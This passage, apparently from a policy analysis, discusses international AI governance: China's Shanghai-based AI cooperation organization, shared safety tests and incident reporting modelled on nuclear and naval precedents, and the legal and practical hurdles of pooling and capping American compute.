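China's main initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. Its main purpose is to help developing countries use AI, and Xi offered their citizens 5,000 training places over five years. The organization might win support for China's views on AI rules, but it does not limit compute.

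Shared safety tests and incident reports are a more promising idea. They would require much less trust than foreign inspectors in data centres, and could give both sides some practice at checking each other's claims. At the Shanghai AI conference, several Chinese participants told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international safety-testing standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Others discussed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted common procedures to avoid collisions while remaining enemies.

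Graylin found that proposals based on the danger of losing control of AI were unlikely to interest Chinese regulators, who mainly worry about the content AI systems produce. The *Qiushi* essay published in November suggests this may be changing. But Graylin's contacts also doubted that the United States would keep its promises, and export controls were their main complaint. China would probably ask for better access to chips in return for any limit on how it used them, but Washington has been restricting that access further.

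### A pooled American project

An American pool would raise many of the same questions, and Chinese negotiators would have more to fear from it. Each of the largest American sites is already big enough for a frontier run on its own. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e, could match Grok 4's training compute in roughly 18 days. A limit of 50,000 H100e per site would require its owner to divide it into at least 22 sites. If the owner only cut the data links between the parts and left them in the same buildings, engineers might need only days to reconnect them.

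The origin of the chips would be less of a problem, since American companies can buy them legally, but ownership would be a bigger one. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take control of private chips under the Fifth Amendment, which allows it to take property for public use if it pays fair compensation. At the prices used earlier, taking even a third of the leading developers' compute could cost tens of billions of dollars, and the companies would probably sue.

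Washington could limit chips without pooling them. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep their large data centres if they accepted monitoring, and Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring private firms to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A merged American project would leave Beijing with fewer labs to monitor, but it would also create a state programme with several times China's compute and give Washington a strong reason to keep foreign inspectors out.
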